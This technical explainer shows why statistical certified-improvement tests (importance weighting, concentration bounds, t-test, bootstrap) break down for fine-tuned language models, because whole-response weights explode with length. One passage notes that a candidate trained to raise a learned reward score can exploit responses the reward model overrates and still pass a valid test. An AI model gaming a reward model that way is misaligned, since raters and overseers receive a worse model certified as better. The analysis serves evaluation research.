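# Why certified policy improvement tests break down for language models

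## How a certified improvement test works, and how a language model fits into it

A certified policy improvement test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a new policy may replace the one in use. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a decision rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. The policy in use is the baseline, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. The test accepts the candidate only if recorded data show, at a stated confidence level, that its average reward is higher than the baseline's. Otherwise the baseline stays in use. The data are logs of the baseline's actions and the rewards that followed, which the test reweights to estimate the candidate's average reward without having to run it.

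Researchers developed these tests for advertising, medical dosing and small control problems, where a policy picks from a handful of actions. A fine-tuned language model is also a policy proposed to replace an older one, so a developer with many rated responses from the old model might hope to certify the new one the same way. The classical form of the test breaks down for language models. The reasons lie in the details of the procedure and are easiest to see after an example where the test works.

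### The procedure

The standard version comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user supplies a level of performance that the new policy must reach and an error probability δ, usually 0.05. Then:

1. Split the logs into a small part and a large part (one fifth and four fifths in the paper).
2. Use the small part to find a single candidate. Any learning method will do, since the guarantee does not depend on where the candidate came from. The paper's own search favours policies that it predicts will pass the later test.
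3. On the large part, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average reward, meaning a number that lies at or below the true average with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate. If not, return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The split is there because of multiple comparisons. If a tester checks two policies on the same data and keeps whichever passes, the chance of a wrong acceptance can reach 2δ, and it can be far higher in a search over thousands of policies. Repeating the test also raises the chance of a wrong acceptance. The 2015 paper gave the chance of at least one bad acceptance over k rounds as at most 2δ; *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

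The original test compares the candidate with a fixed number, which in the experiments was an estimate of the baseline's performance. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) point out in *CSPI-MT* that the test ignores the uncertainty in this estimate. They instead compute a lower bound on the gain, which is the candidate's performance minus the baseline's, and accept the candidate if the bound is above zero. From here on, "certified improvement test" refers to this version.

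The accept-or-refuse template is also called Seldonian. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) generalised it from reward to any measure g of undesirable behaviour. The algorithm must return a solution with g ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. If g is the baseline's reward minus the candidate's, this is the improvement test. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the paper's algorithm never made low blood sugar more prevalent in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Later work applied the template to fine-tuning from human feedback.

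### Reweighting the logs

Write b(y | x) for the probability that the baseline takes action y in situation x, and c(y | x) for the candidate's probability. The importance weight of a logged action is

w(x, y) = c(y | x) / b(y | x).

An action that the candidate takes twice as often as the baseline counts double, and one that it takes half as often counts half. The average of w · r over the log, where r is the reward, is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's reward because b cancels:

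Σ b(y | x) · [c(y | x) / b(y | x)] · r(x, y) = Σ c(y | x) · r(x, y).

The left side is the long-run average of the weighted log, and the right side is what the candidate would earn. The cancellation requires b to be above zero wherever c is. If the candidate takes an action that the baseline never takes, the log has no record of it, and with non-negative rewards the estimate comes out too low. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that the lower bound still holds in that case, so the error makes the test more likely to refuse the candidate.

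Averaging (w − 1) · r instead estimates the gain, which is the candidate's value minus the baseline's. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) studies this difference. The variance of the estimated gain is the variance of the candidate's estimate plus that of the baseline's, minus twice their covariance. Both estimates use the same logged rewards, so for similar policies the covariance is large and much of the noise cancels.

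Unequal weights waste data, and the effective sample size measures how much:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If every weight is 1, this equals n, the number of records. If one weight dwarfs the others, it is close to 1. Two measures of the distance between policies are tied to it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of w² under the baseline, minus one. Since the weights average one, that is just their variance, and in a large log the effective sample size is about n / (1 + χ²). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log w under the candidate, in nats if the logarithm is natural. The two obey

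1 + χ² ≥ e^KL,

because the average of w² under the baseline equals the average of w under the candidate, which is at least the exponential of the average of log w. So a KL of 0.1 nats costs about a tenth of the data or more, and a KL of 3 nats leaves at most a twentieth. This tilts the test towards caution in a way that has nothing to do with quality. As Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, observe, candidates that resemble the logging policy get low-variance estimates and therefore a better chance of passing.

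### Getting the lower bound

The most careful method uses a concentration inequality. The simplest is Hoeffding's, which applies to n independent values between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than the sample mean minus M · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), whatever the shape of the distribution. The trouble is that M must be no smaller than the largest possible weighted reward, even if the sample contains none that large.

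The evaluation paper by Thomas and colleagues illustrates the problem with 100,000 logged runs of Mountain Car, a toy control task, with up to twenty steps per run. The largest weighted reward they observed was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 10^9.4. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that by definition lies between 0 and 1. An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance and depends less on the range, gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues instead capped each weighted reward at a threshold chosen on a separate slice of the data. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original mean. Their method gave a lower bound of 0.154, against a sample mean of 0.191.

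*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives newer inequalities that don't require a known maximum weight and stay valid however often the tester checks the results before stopping. The width of the resulting confidence intervals depends on the observed variance of the weighted rewards, so very uneven weights still make the intervals wide.

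Student's t-test sets the bound at the sample mean minus a multiple of the standard error. It assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large n. The bootstrap redraws the log with replacement, 2,000 times in the 2015 paper, and calculates the bound from the spread of the redrawn means. It assumes that the log is representative of the population behind it. Neither method accounts for a rare, enormous weight that has not yet appeared in the log, so Thomas and colleagues call tests built on them "semi-safe", and the Seldonian paper calls them "quasi-Seldonian".

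In practice, people often use approximate methods instead of concentration bounds. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) uses normal-approximation intervals because concentration bounds are worst-case. A simulation in the 2015 improvement paper gives this choice some support. It used a skewed distribution meant to resemble weighted rewards, with a permitted error rate of 5%. The concentration bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size, while the t-test's started below 5% and approached it as the sample grew. But the simulated distribution, a gamma, has a much lighter tail than weights that can reach 10^9.4.

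### False passes and power

A false pass occurs when the test accepts a candidate that is worse than the baseline. A test is valid if this happens with probability at most δ. Its power is the probability that it accepts a candidate that is better than the baseline. A test can be valid without having any power. For example, a test that rejects every candidate never produces a false pass, but it is useless because it never accepts a better candidate.

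Real tests can come close to this. With 50 logged runs of Mountain Car, the concentration-bound version of the 2015 test never changed the policy in 100 trials. It did with 900 runs, or with 400 when the search for a candidate stayed closer to the initial policy. All three versions of the test reached an optimal policy with 5,000 runs. When Thomas and colleagues ran the procedure repeatedly, false passes occurred in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and in none on their other two problems, against a permitted 5%. These low rates are reassuring about safety, but they also mean that the tests rejected more candidates than they had to.

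In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) tuned the 2015 test to compare it with their own method, which copies the baseline wherever the data contain too few visits to an action. The test performed best at δ = 0.9, which permits a 90% error rate, presumably because stricter settings kept returning the baseline.

Better design recovers some of the loss. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves uncertain cases to the baseline and tests only the remaining changes. It reports the mistake rate and the improvement rate separately in simulations with two actions. The mistake rate stayed at or below 5%, and with 1,000 or more records the method found improvements more often than the 2015 test did.

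The error probability δ limits how often a bad candidate passes, but it doesn't directly limit the share of accepted candidates that are bad. Low power makes a pass both rarer and less informative, because fewer good candidates pass while the limit on bad ones stays the same. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, 90 of them very slightly worse than the baseline and 10 better, with δ = 0.05 and 20% power. It should expect to accept two good candidates and up to 4.5 bad ones.

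### An example with ten actions

A help desk answers one recurring question with one of ten stock replies and logs a reward of 1 if the customer's problem was resolved and 0 if it wasn't. The baseline picks a reply uniformly at random. This setup is close to real use. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues computed such lower bounds from about 20,000 visits to a bank website with 7 offers and about 250,000 visits to one with 12, both served by a random strategy.

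The desk has 5,000 logged replies. It uses 1,000 to choose a candidate, which doubles the probability of the two replies that looked best, halves that of the four that looked worst and leaves the other four alone. The remaining 4,000 records are for the test:

| Replies | Baseline probability (each) | Candidate probability (each) | Weight | Test records | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two best | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 800 | 560 |
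| Four middling | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Four worst | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 640 |

The baseline succeeded 2,000 times in 4,000, a rate of 0.50. The candidate's estimated rate is (2 × 560 + 1 × 800 + 0.5 × 640) / 4,000 = 0.56, so the estimated gain is 0.06.

Each record contributes (w − 1) · r to that gain: 1 for a success with one of the best replies, −0.5 for a success with one of the worst, and 0 otherwise. These values have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the standard error of their mean is 0.42 / √4,000, or about 0.0066. The t-test's 95% lower bound is 0.06 − 1.645 × 0.0066, or about 0.049. Hoeffding's inequality, with a range of 1.5, subtracts 0.029 and gives a lower bound of 0.031. Both bounds are above zero, so the desk can switch to the candidate without first trying it on customers.

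There is even room to spare. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gain unchanged, because w − 1 averages zero, and Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the constant that minimises the variance. Here it is 0.6, and it cuts the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.26. (Strictly, the desk should estimate it from the first 1,000 records.)

The test succeeds because the policies are close and the log covers everything the candidate does. No weight exceeds 2, and each reply appears about 400 times. χ² is 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.14 nats, and the effective sample size is about 3,077 out of 4,000. If the true gain is 0.06, each test accepts the candidate almost every time. With only 50 test records, the t-test would accept the same candidate about one time in four, and the Hoeffding test would almost never accept it.

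### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then samples one token from these probabilities and repeats the process until it produces an end marker. The finished text is the response. The reward usually comes only after the response is complete, for example when a program passes its checks or a rater gives a grade.

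There are two ways to fit this into the framework. In the one-step view the prompt is the situation and the whole response is a single action, like a stock reply, except that the list of replies is astronomically long. In the token-by-token view the prefix is the situation, each token is an action, and a response is a sequence of decisions with a reward at the end. The weight is the same in both. A model's probability for a response y with T tokens is the product of its token probabilities, so

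c(y | x) / b(y | x) = ∏ c(y_t | x, y_<t) / b(y_t | x, y_<t), for t from 1 to T,

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The left side is the one-step weight. The right side is the product of the token ratios, which is how Thomas and colleagues define the weight of a sequence of decisions. Take a three-token response to which the baseline gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the candidate 0.6, 0.18 and 0.6. The response probabilities are 0.04 and 0.0648, with a ratio of 1.62. The token ratios are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and their product is also 1.62.

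The baseline's probabilities must be the ones it used to generate the log, including the effect of sampling temperature. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before sampling. A baseline that does this gives those tokens zero probability, so the log contains no information about any response that includes one.

### What a test could certify

For a mathematics problem the reward can be a check of the final answer. For most requests no such check exists, and developers collect preference pairs instead: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a rater preferred. The usual way to turn these into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score s and sets the probability that raters prefer y to y′ at

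1 / (1 + e^−(s(x, y) − s(x, y′))).

A learned reward model is a neural network that computes s, trained to make the collected labels as probable as possible. Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter, because adding the same constant to all their scores changes neither the model's predictions nor the expected gain of one policy over another.

A certificate can therefore refer to at least three different quantities. The strongest claim concerns the true reward, the outcome that someone cares about, and it requires true outcomes or ratings for the records in the test. A certificate on the learned reward is much easier to obtain, because the reward model can score any response with little computation, but it covers only that score. A candidate trained to raise the score may do so with responses that the reward model overrates, in which case a valid test can accept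 a model that the raters would judge to be worse.

The third quantity is the win rate, the probability that a rater prefers the candidate's response to the baseline's on the same prompt. A win rate above one half looks like improvement, but the candidate's average reward can still be lower than the baseline's. Suppose the candidate's reward is 1 point higher than the baseline's on 70% of prompts and 3 points lower on the rest. Its average reward is then 0.2 points lower, but its win rate under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 53%. Whether the candidate counts as better depends on how much the bad cases matter, which a developer has to decide before choosing the test.

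Logged pairs are enough to estimate the candidate's win rate against the baseline, without any new responses, if the baseline generated both responses in each pair independently. The estimate is an average over all pairs, where a pair counts as w if the first response won and as zero otherwise. The weight w is again the full product of token ratios, here for the first response. With this weighting, the first response represents the candidate's and the unweighted second response represents the baseline's.

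## How importance weights explode as responses get longer

In the help-desk example, no importance weight was larger than 2, because each record held a single choice among ten replies. A language model makes hundreds or thousands of choices in one response, and the response's weight is the product of all its token ratios. Even when every ratio is close to 1, the product can be many orders of magnitude larger or smaller than 1, so the number of logged responses that a certified improvement test needs grows exponentially with response length.

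### Multiplying many small changes

Suppose a candidate differs only slightly from the baseline. At each position, the baseline is equally likely to generate a token that the candidate makes 10% more probable or one that the candidate makes 10% less probable, so the token ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9. The ratio averages 1, as token ratios always do under the baseline, and its square averages (1.21 + 0.81) / 2 = 1.01. The excess over 1 is the chi-squared divergence for one token, χ² = 0.01. For a one-token response, this would reduce the test's effective sample size by about 1%.

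If the token ratios are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The mean squared weight of a response with T tokens is therefore

average of w² = (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is the value for one token.

This comes to 1.1 for 10 tokens, 2.7 for 100 and about 21,000 for 1,000. The effective sample size is about n divided by this number, so by that measure 21,000 logged responses of 1,000 tokens each are worth about as much as one response from the candidate itself.

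The weights are also lopsided, even though they average 1. A typical 1,000-token response contains about 500 ratios of 1.1 and 500 of 0.9, which gives a weight of (1.1 × 0.9)^500, or about 0.007. Rare large weights bring the average up to 1. The largest possible weight is 1.1^1,000, or about 2 × 10^41.

This growth doesn't require the token ratios to be independent, and in practice they aren't, because each token changes the prefix for the next ones. If χ² is at least 0.01 after every prefix, the mean squared weight is at least 1.01^T, which follows from averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on. The growth is slower when the two models assign the same token probabilities at many positions. If they differ at only 50 positions in a 1,000-token response, the weights behave like those of a 50-token response.

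The same weights appear in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model often trains on responses generated by a slightly older copy of itself. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a training method built around whole-response weights in *VESPO*, and note that the variance grows exponentially with length. Their code works with the logarithm of the weight and exponentiates only at the last step, to avoid numerical overflow. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the gradient based on these weights as usually intractable, because of the range and variance of sequence probabilities. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) connects the problem to the "curse of the horizon" from older reinforcement learning work, in which small shifts per step give heavy-tailed weights and a few samples can dominate each update.

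### The logarithm of the weight

The logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term per token. If the sum isn't dominated by a few tokens, it is roughly normally distributed, and a single number then determines the whole distribution of weights.

Let log w have mean m and variance s² on the baseline's responses. A variable with a normal logarithm averages exp(m + s²/2), and since the weights average 1, m must be −s²/2. On the candidate's own responses, log w has the same variance but a mean of +s²/2. (Multiplying the baseline's distribution by w turns it into the candidate's, and for a normal logarithm this shifts the mean up by s².) The average of log w under the candidate is the whole-response KL by definition. Calling it K gives s² = 2K, and three results follow:

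- On logged responses, log w is typically about −K, give or take √(2K).
- On the candidate's responses, it is typically about +K, with the same spread.
- The mean squared weight is exp(2K).

In the 10% example, K is 5.0 nats at 1,000 tokens. The formula gives a mean squared weight of about 22,000, close to the exact value of 21,000.

The whole-response KL, K, is the sum over positions of the expected per-token KL, with prefixes taken from the candidate. This is the chain rule, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026), an analysis of how reinforcement learning shifts token probabilities, includes as a lemma. It holds exactly, without assuming independence or normality. If the per-token KL averages 0.01 nats over the positions of a 1,000-token response, K is 10 nats. At a fixed average per-token KL, K therefore grows in proportion to length, and the weights depend on the exponential of K.

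*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same opposite signs when comparing three models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on competition mathematics problems. The trained model's token log-probability minus the base model's has a negative tail on text that the base model wrote and a positive tail on text that the trained model wrote. A log of baseline responses therefore contains mostly responses that the candidate makes less likely, and few that it makes more likely.

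Under the normal approximation, the KL from candidate to baseline equals the KL from baseline to candidate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) offers some evidence that this holds for small updates. In its experiments training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, penalising either direction gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL. The paper speculates that the two directions are nearly equal while the KL is low, but could differ in long training runs.

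### How many logged responses are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(K) samples are necessary and sufficient for a reward between 0 and 1, as long as log w does not vary too much around its mean.

If n = exp(K + t) with t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the reweighted estimate is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > K + t/2).

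If n = exp(K − t), consider a reward that is always 1, so that the estimate is simply the average weight and should equal 1. The probability that it reaches even 1 − η is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ K − t/2) / (1 − η).

Both probabilities P are for responses drawn from the candidate. They are small only if log w rarely differs from K by more than t/2, which is the condition on the spread. If log w typically differs from K by s, the sample must be larger than exp(K) by a factor of roughly exp(s), or the exponential of a few times s, before the estimate is reliable. For long responses made of many small changes, K grows in proportion to length and s only as its square root. The threshold then becomes sharp on a logarithmic scale because s shrinks relative to K, although exp(s) can still be a large factor in the number of responses.

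About half of the candidate's probability lies on responses with log w above K. The baseline produces such responses with probability very roughly exp(−K), so a log of far fewer than exp(K) responses usually contains none of them.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) reaches a similar limit by a counting argument that doesn't require a condition on the spread. If n records have weights that sum to 1, the KL of those weights from equal weights is at most log n, which it reaches when one record has all the weight. So n records cannot represent a candidate that is much more than log n nats away from the baseline, and for 10,000 records log n is 9.2. The paper's theorem shows that at K = 12 and with fewer than about 20,000 records, there is at least an even chance that either the average weight is more than 10% too high or the reweighted estimate of K is wrong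 by more than 1 nat.

For responses of 1,000 tokens, the numbers are:

| Per-token KL (nats) | Whole-response KL, K | Typical weight in the log, exp(−K) | Responses needed, about exp(K) | Mean squared weight, exp(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.00005 | 22,000 | 5 × 10^8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4 × 10^−44 | 3 × 10^43 | 7 × 10^86 |

Three responses are not enough to certify anything. The fourth column includes only the effect of the difference between the models, and ordinary sampling noise adds to it. The exact entries in the last row hardly matter, since no log will ever hold that many responses.

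The last two columns differ because the mean and the variance depend on different responses. The mean comes from responses with log w near K, which are typical of the candidate, while the mean square comes from responses with log w near 3K, which even the candidate almost never writes. At K = 10, only about four in a million of the candidate's responses have log w of 30 or more. These responses add almost nothing to the average reward, but their squared weights are large enough to dominate the variance. A rule based on the variance therefore requires more data than a roughly correct estimate needs.

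Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin tosses. Suppose the log records 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. This is like a 100-token response with a vocabulary of two. Their KL formula gives a required sample size of about 3,700, and the variance formula gives about 2.8 million.

Even exp(K) responses are too few for a certificate. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that the estimate converges exactly when the weight of a response drawn from the candidate, divided by n, tends to zero. If log w is normal, n must exceed exp(K) by a factor whose logarithm is large compared with the spread of log w, √(2K). At K = 10 the spread is 4.5. By the normal approximation, we would then need about 260,000 logged responses before we can expect even one from the higher-weight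 half of the candidate's probability, and about 2 billion before we can expect one from the top 5%.

### What a log below the threshold contains

In the middle row of the table, log w has mean −10 and standard deviation 4.5 on the baseline's responses. Many developers could collect a log of 10,000 responses. The largest of 10,000 normal draws usually lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest weight in that log should be around 760.

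The candidate produces responses with weights up to 760 only about 23% of the time. The other 77% of the time, it produces responses that the log probably lacks. Missing responses contribute zero, so the average weight in such a log is usually around a quarter, when it should be 1. A candidate with a true reward of 0.6 would typically get an estimate of about 0.14, so it would appear 0.36 worse than a baseline at 0.5 when it is actually 0.1 better.

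The estimate is nevertheless unbiased, so some logs must give estimates that are too high. About one log in twelve contains a response with a weight above 10,000. That response alone pushes the average weight above 1, and if its reward is 1, the estimated reward is also above 1, which the true value cannot be. In about one log in sixty, the estimate can be more than five times too high. These errors cancel when averaged over many logs, but a developer deciding on a release has only one log.

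By the same calculation, a log of 10,000 responses covers about 99% of the candidate's probability at K = 1, but only about 10^−25 of it at K = 100.

### Concentration bounds that use the maximum weight

Hoeffding's inequality remains valid however uneven the weights are, but it quickly becomes uninformative because the amount it subtracts is proportional to M, the largest possible weighted reward. In the 10% example, M is about 2 × 10^41 at 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 responses and δ = 0.05, the bound subtracts about 3 × 10^39 from a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing the subtraction to 0.05 would take more than 10^85 responses. An empirical Bernstein bound is better, since its term containing M shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, but it would still require more than 10^43 responses.

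Importance weights can grow faster in real models than in the example, because real token ratios aren't limited to 1.1. If the baseline gives a token a probability of one in a million and the candidate gives it one half, that token's ratio is 500,000. A tester would also have to know in advance the largest possible product of these ratios, over responses that no one has seen. The same difficulty arises with Mountain Car in the evaluation paper by Thomas and colleagues, but the sequence here is fifty times as long.

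### Truncated weights

Thomas and colleagues capped the weighted rewards at a threshold for Mountain Car. Capping removes the dependence on M and keeps the lower bound valid when rewards are non-negative. Missing responses count as zero in the bound, so they don't cause false passes.

Capping the weights keeps the test safe but reduces its power. Suppose K = 10, the tester has 10,000 responses, and the candidate earns the full reward of 1 every time. Even with the best cap, a weight of about 20, an empirical Bernstein lower bound on the candidate's reward averages about 0.05, so the candidate would pass only if the baseline's reward were below that. A lower cap would discard more of the reward, and a higher one would make the bound looser.

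A sharper inequality can help only to a limited extent, because the log covers about 23% of the candidate's probability. A valid lower bound has to allow for zero reward on the rest, so it will usually stay below about 0.23, even for a perfect candidate. The same limit applies to the newer bounds by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, which need no maximum weight. Unless the candidate is much closer to the baseline or the log is much larger, such a test can accept an improvement only when the baseline is very poor.

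Rewards must be non-negative to guarantee that capping the weights doesn't raise the mean. If a wrong answer earns −1 and a correct one earns 0, capping large weights removes some of the penalty, and the capped mean can exceed the true one. A tester can fix this by shifting the rewards so that the lowest possible value is zero.

### The t-test and the bootstrap

The t-test does not need M and often gives a narrow interval, but below the threshold the interval can be narrow and wrong. The standard error is computed from the weights in the log. If these are all close to zero, so is their variance, and nothing in the data shows that large weights are missing.

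Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is a general defect of the estimated variance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance falls below it with high probability, whatever the two distributions are. But the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large. Their bound on the first sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result matters only in principle. In the more practical coin-toss example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample grew from 1 to a million, even at sample sizes where the actual error was large.

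Whether this leads to a false pass depends on how the tester defines the rewards. Suppose K = 100, the baseline is right half the time, and the test uses 10,000 responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the weights are nearly zero. The simplest estimate of the gain, the average of (w − 1) · r, is then about −0.5, so the test rejects every candidate.

But suppose the tester first subtracts a constant of 0.6 from the rewards to reduce the variance, as in the help-desk example. Each record now contributes (w − 1) · (r − 0.6), which is about 0.6 − r when w is near zero. The average is +0.1, with a standard error of 0.005, so the t-test shows a gain of at least 0.09 at 95% confidence. The result would be the same for almost any candidate this far from the baseline, including one that answers every question wrongly. Subtracting a constant is harmless when the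 weights in the log average about 1, but here they average about zero, so the subtraction adds about 0.6 to the estimated gain.

This can happen with a common reward convention. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026), for example, uses rewards of +1 and −1 for arithmetic puzzles. A baseline that solves 8% of such puzzles has an average reward of −0.84. If all the weights are near zero, the new policy's estimated average reward is also near zero, so the estimated gain is about +0.84.

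The bootstrap gives the same answer as the t-test in these cases because it only resamples responses already in the log. Checking the average weight does expose the problem in the examples above, since the average should be close to 1 but is close to 0.

### Self-normalised intervals

Self-normalisation removes even that warning, because it divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights, so the weights it uses always add up to 1. This keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards and usually reduces its variance. However, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a second version of their theorem for this estimate, and the threshold is still about exp(K) samples.

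Their proof of the lower half contains an example of silent failure. With K = 50 and 10,000 responses, let the reward be 0 for responses with log w above about 30 and 1 for all others. Under the normal approximation, the candidate's true reward is 0.02, since nearly all of its responses are above that threshold. The log almost certainly contains no such responses, in which case every logged reward is 1, the estimate is exactly 1, and the estimated standard error is exactly 0. The original 2015 form of the test, with a fixed required level such as 0.9, would accept this candidate. The example is artificial, but a model that picks up a new kind of bad answer during fine-tuning would look much the same, because its failures are responses that the baseline hardly ever wrote.

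A more common failure occurs when one response outweighs all the others, as it usually does when K is near 100. Suppose one response carries 90% of the total weight, and the rest is spread over thousands of responses that are right half the time. If the heavy response is correct, the estimated reward is 0.95. The usual formula multiplies each response's share of the weight by its distance from the estimate. This gives a standard error of about 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and a lower bound of about 0.88. If the heavy response is wrong, the estimate is 0.05. The test therefore accepts or refuses the candidate based on a single answer, even though the interval is as narrow as it would be with much more evidence.

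The effective sample size would be close to 1 in this case, which would reveal the problem. But it can also look acceptable when large parts of the candidate's behaviour are missing from the log. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a related check, the largest weight's expected share of the total, with 0.01 as a possible limit. In the coin-toss example, this share stayed high in small samples, correctly indicating a problem. They also give a counterexample in which the target puts half of its probability on a single outcome that the log is unlikely to contain. When that outcome is missing, all observed weights are equal and the share looks acceptable.

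Estimating K from the logged responses doesn't solve the problem either. By Sanz-Alonso's counting argument, the KL of the normalised weights cannot exceed log n, so with 10,000 responses the estimate would be at most 9.2 nats, even if K were 100. Averaging log w over responses sampled from the candidate measures K directly and requires no rewards or labels. At K = 10, a hundred responses are enough to estimate K to within about 0.9 nats.

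### Weights measured on real models

Some of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 need to be converted before they fit the table above. Under the normal approximation, an effective sample size that is a fraction f of the log's size corresponds to K = −½ ln f.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) computed whole-response weights for several language model policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Before any stabilisation, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log, which corresponds to a K of more than 2.3 nats. The true K may be far higher, because observed weights understate the spread when the log is too small. The self-normalised estimator ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The policies differed in model or prompt, so these results apply to fine-tuned candidates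 only by analogy.

Their control case is more worrying for anyone who hopes to certify a small update. One policy was a clone of the baseline, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but they measured 26%. They attribute this to unreliable probabilities, which they obtained by feeding finished text back into a model through an API. The results depend on how the provider implements this step. Even with no change to the model, this noise reduces the effective sample size as much as a K of about 0.7 nats would.

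Reinforcement learning systems have a version of the same problem, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model parameters. Han and Hu (2026) write in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that these small discrepancies add up over long agentic traces (records of a model working through a task in many steps), until the whole-response weights can span several orders of magnitude.

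*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked whole-response weights while training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. The system periodically synchronised the copy of the model that generated the responses, so the copy was only slightly out of date. Even so, the weights typically shrank as responses got longer, and their mean departed from 1. Exact weights average 1 in the long run however far apart two policies are, so the mismatch between policies that Do and colleagues inferred would not by itself explain a persistent departure. Either the batches missed the rare large weights, or the recorded probabilities were not quite the ones used for sampling.

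Li and colleagues give the clearest figure for the effect of training. In one of their set-ups, the initial model generates the responses for all 40 training steps, so the ratios compare the model in training directly with its starting point, as a certified improvement test would. For Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the actual sample size at step 11. By the normal approximation, that corresponds to a KL of about 0.35 nats per token. This estimate is probably too high, because the ratios had a heavy tail, which made the effective sample size fall below half three steps earlier than it would have with a normal distribution.

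| Comparison | Measurement | Approximate whole-response KL |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and its clone (Landesberg and Narayan) | Effective sample size 26% | 0.7 nats, all of it noise |
| Baseline and different policies (Landesberg and Narayan) | Effective sample size below 1% | More than 2.3 nats |
| Qwen3-1.7B before and after 11 steps (Li and colleagues) | Effective sample size of the token ratios just below 50% | 35 nats at 100 tokens, 350 at 1,000, both probably too high |

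Even if the true value for Qwen were only a tenth of the converted one, or 0.035 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would have a K of 35. The exp(K) rule would then require about 1.6 × 10^15 logged responses, which is infeasible. The early crossing also shows that the normal approximation can be too optimistic, since the measured effective sample size fell faster than predicted.

Training does not always move a model this far this fast. Li and colleagues used a high learning rate in short runs. Many developers also penalise KL during training, and in the Llama experiments a stronger penalty let the model reach the same training reward at a lower KL. But a certificate needs a low K. With 10,000 logged responses, the normal approximation gives an effective sample size of about 1,350 at K = 1, about 180 at K = 2 and about 25 at K = 3. For 1,000-token responses, K = 2 is an average of only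 0.002 nats per token.

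## What the number of possible responses adds to the problem

The weights depend only on how much the two models differ, so the number of possible responses doesn't by itself make them explode. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a candidate copies the baseline everywhere except at the first token, where it makes tokens with half of the total probability 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. Each of the 10^5,000 responses then has a weight of 1.1 or 0.9. The test's effective sample size falls by about 1%, as it would if there were only two possible responses.

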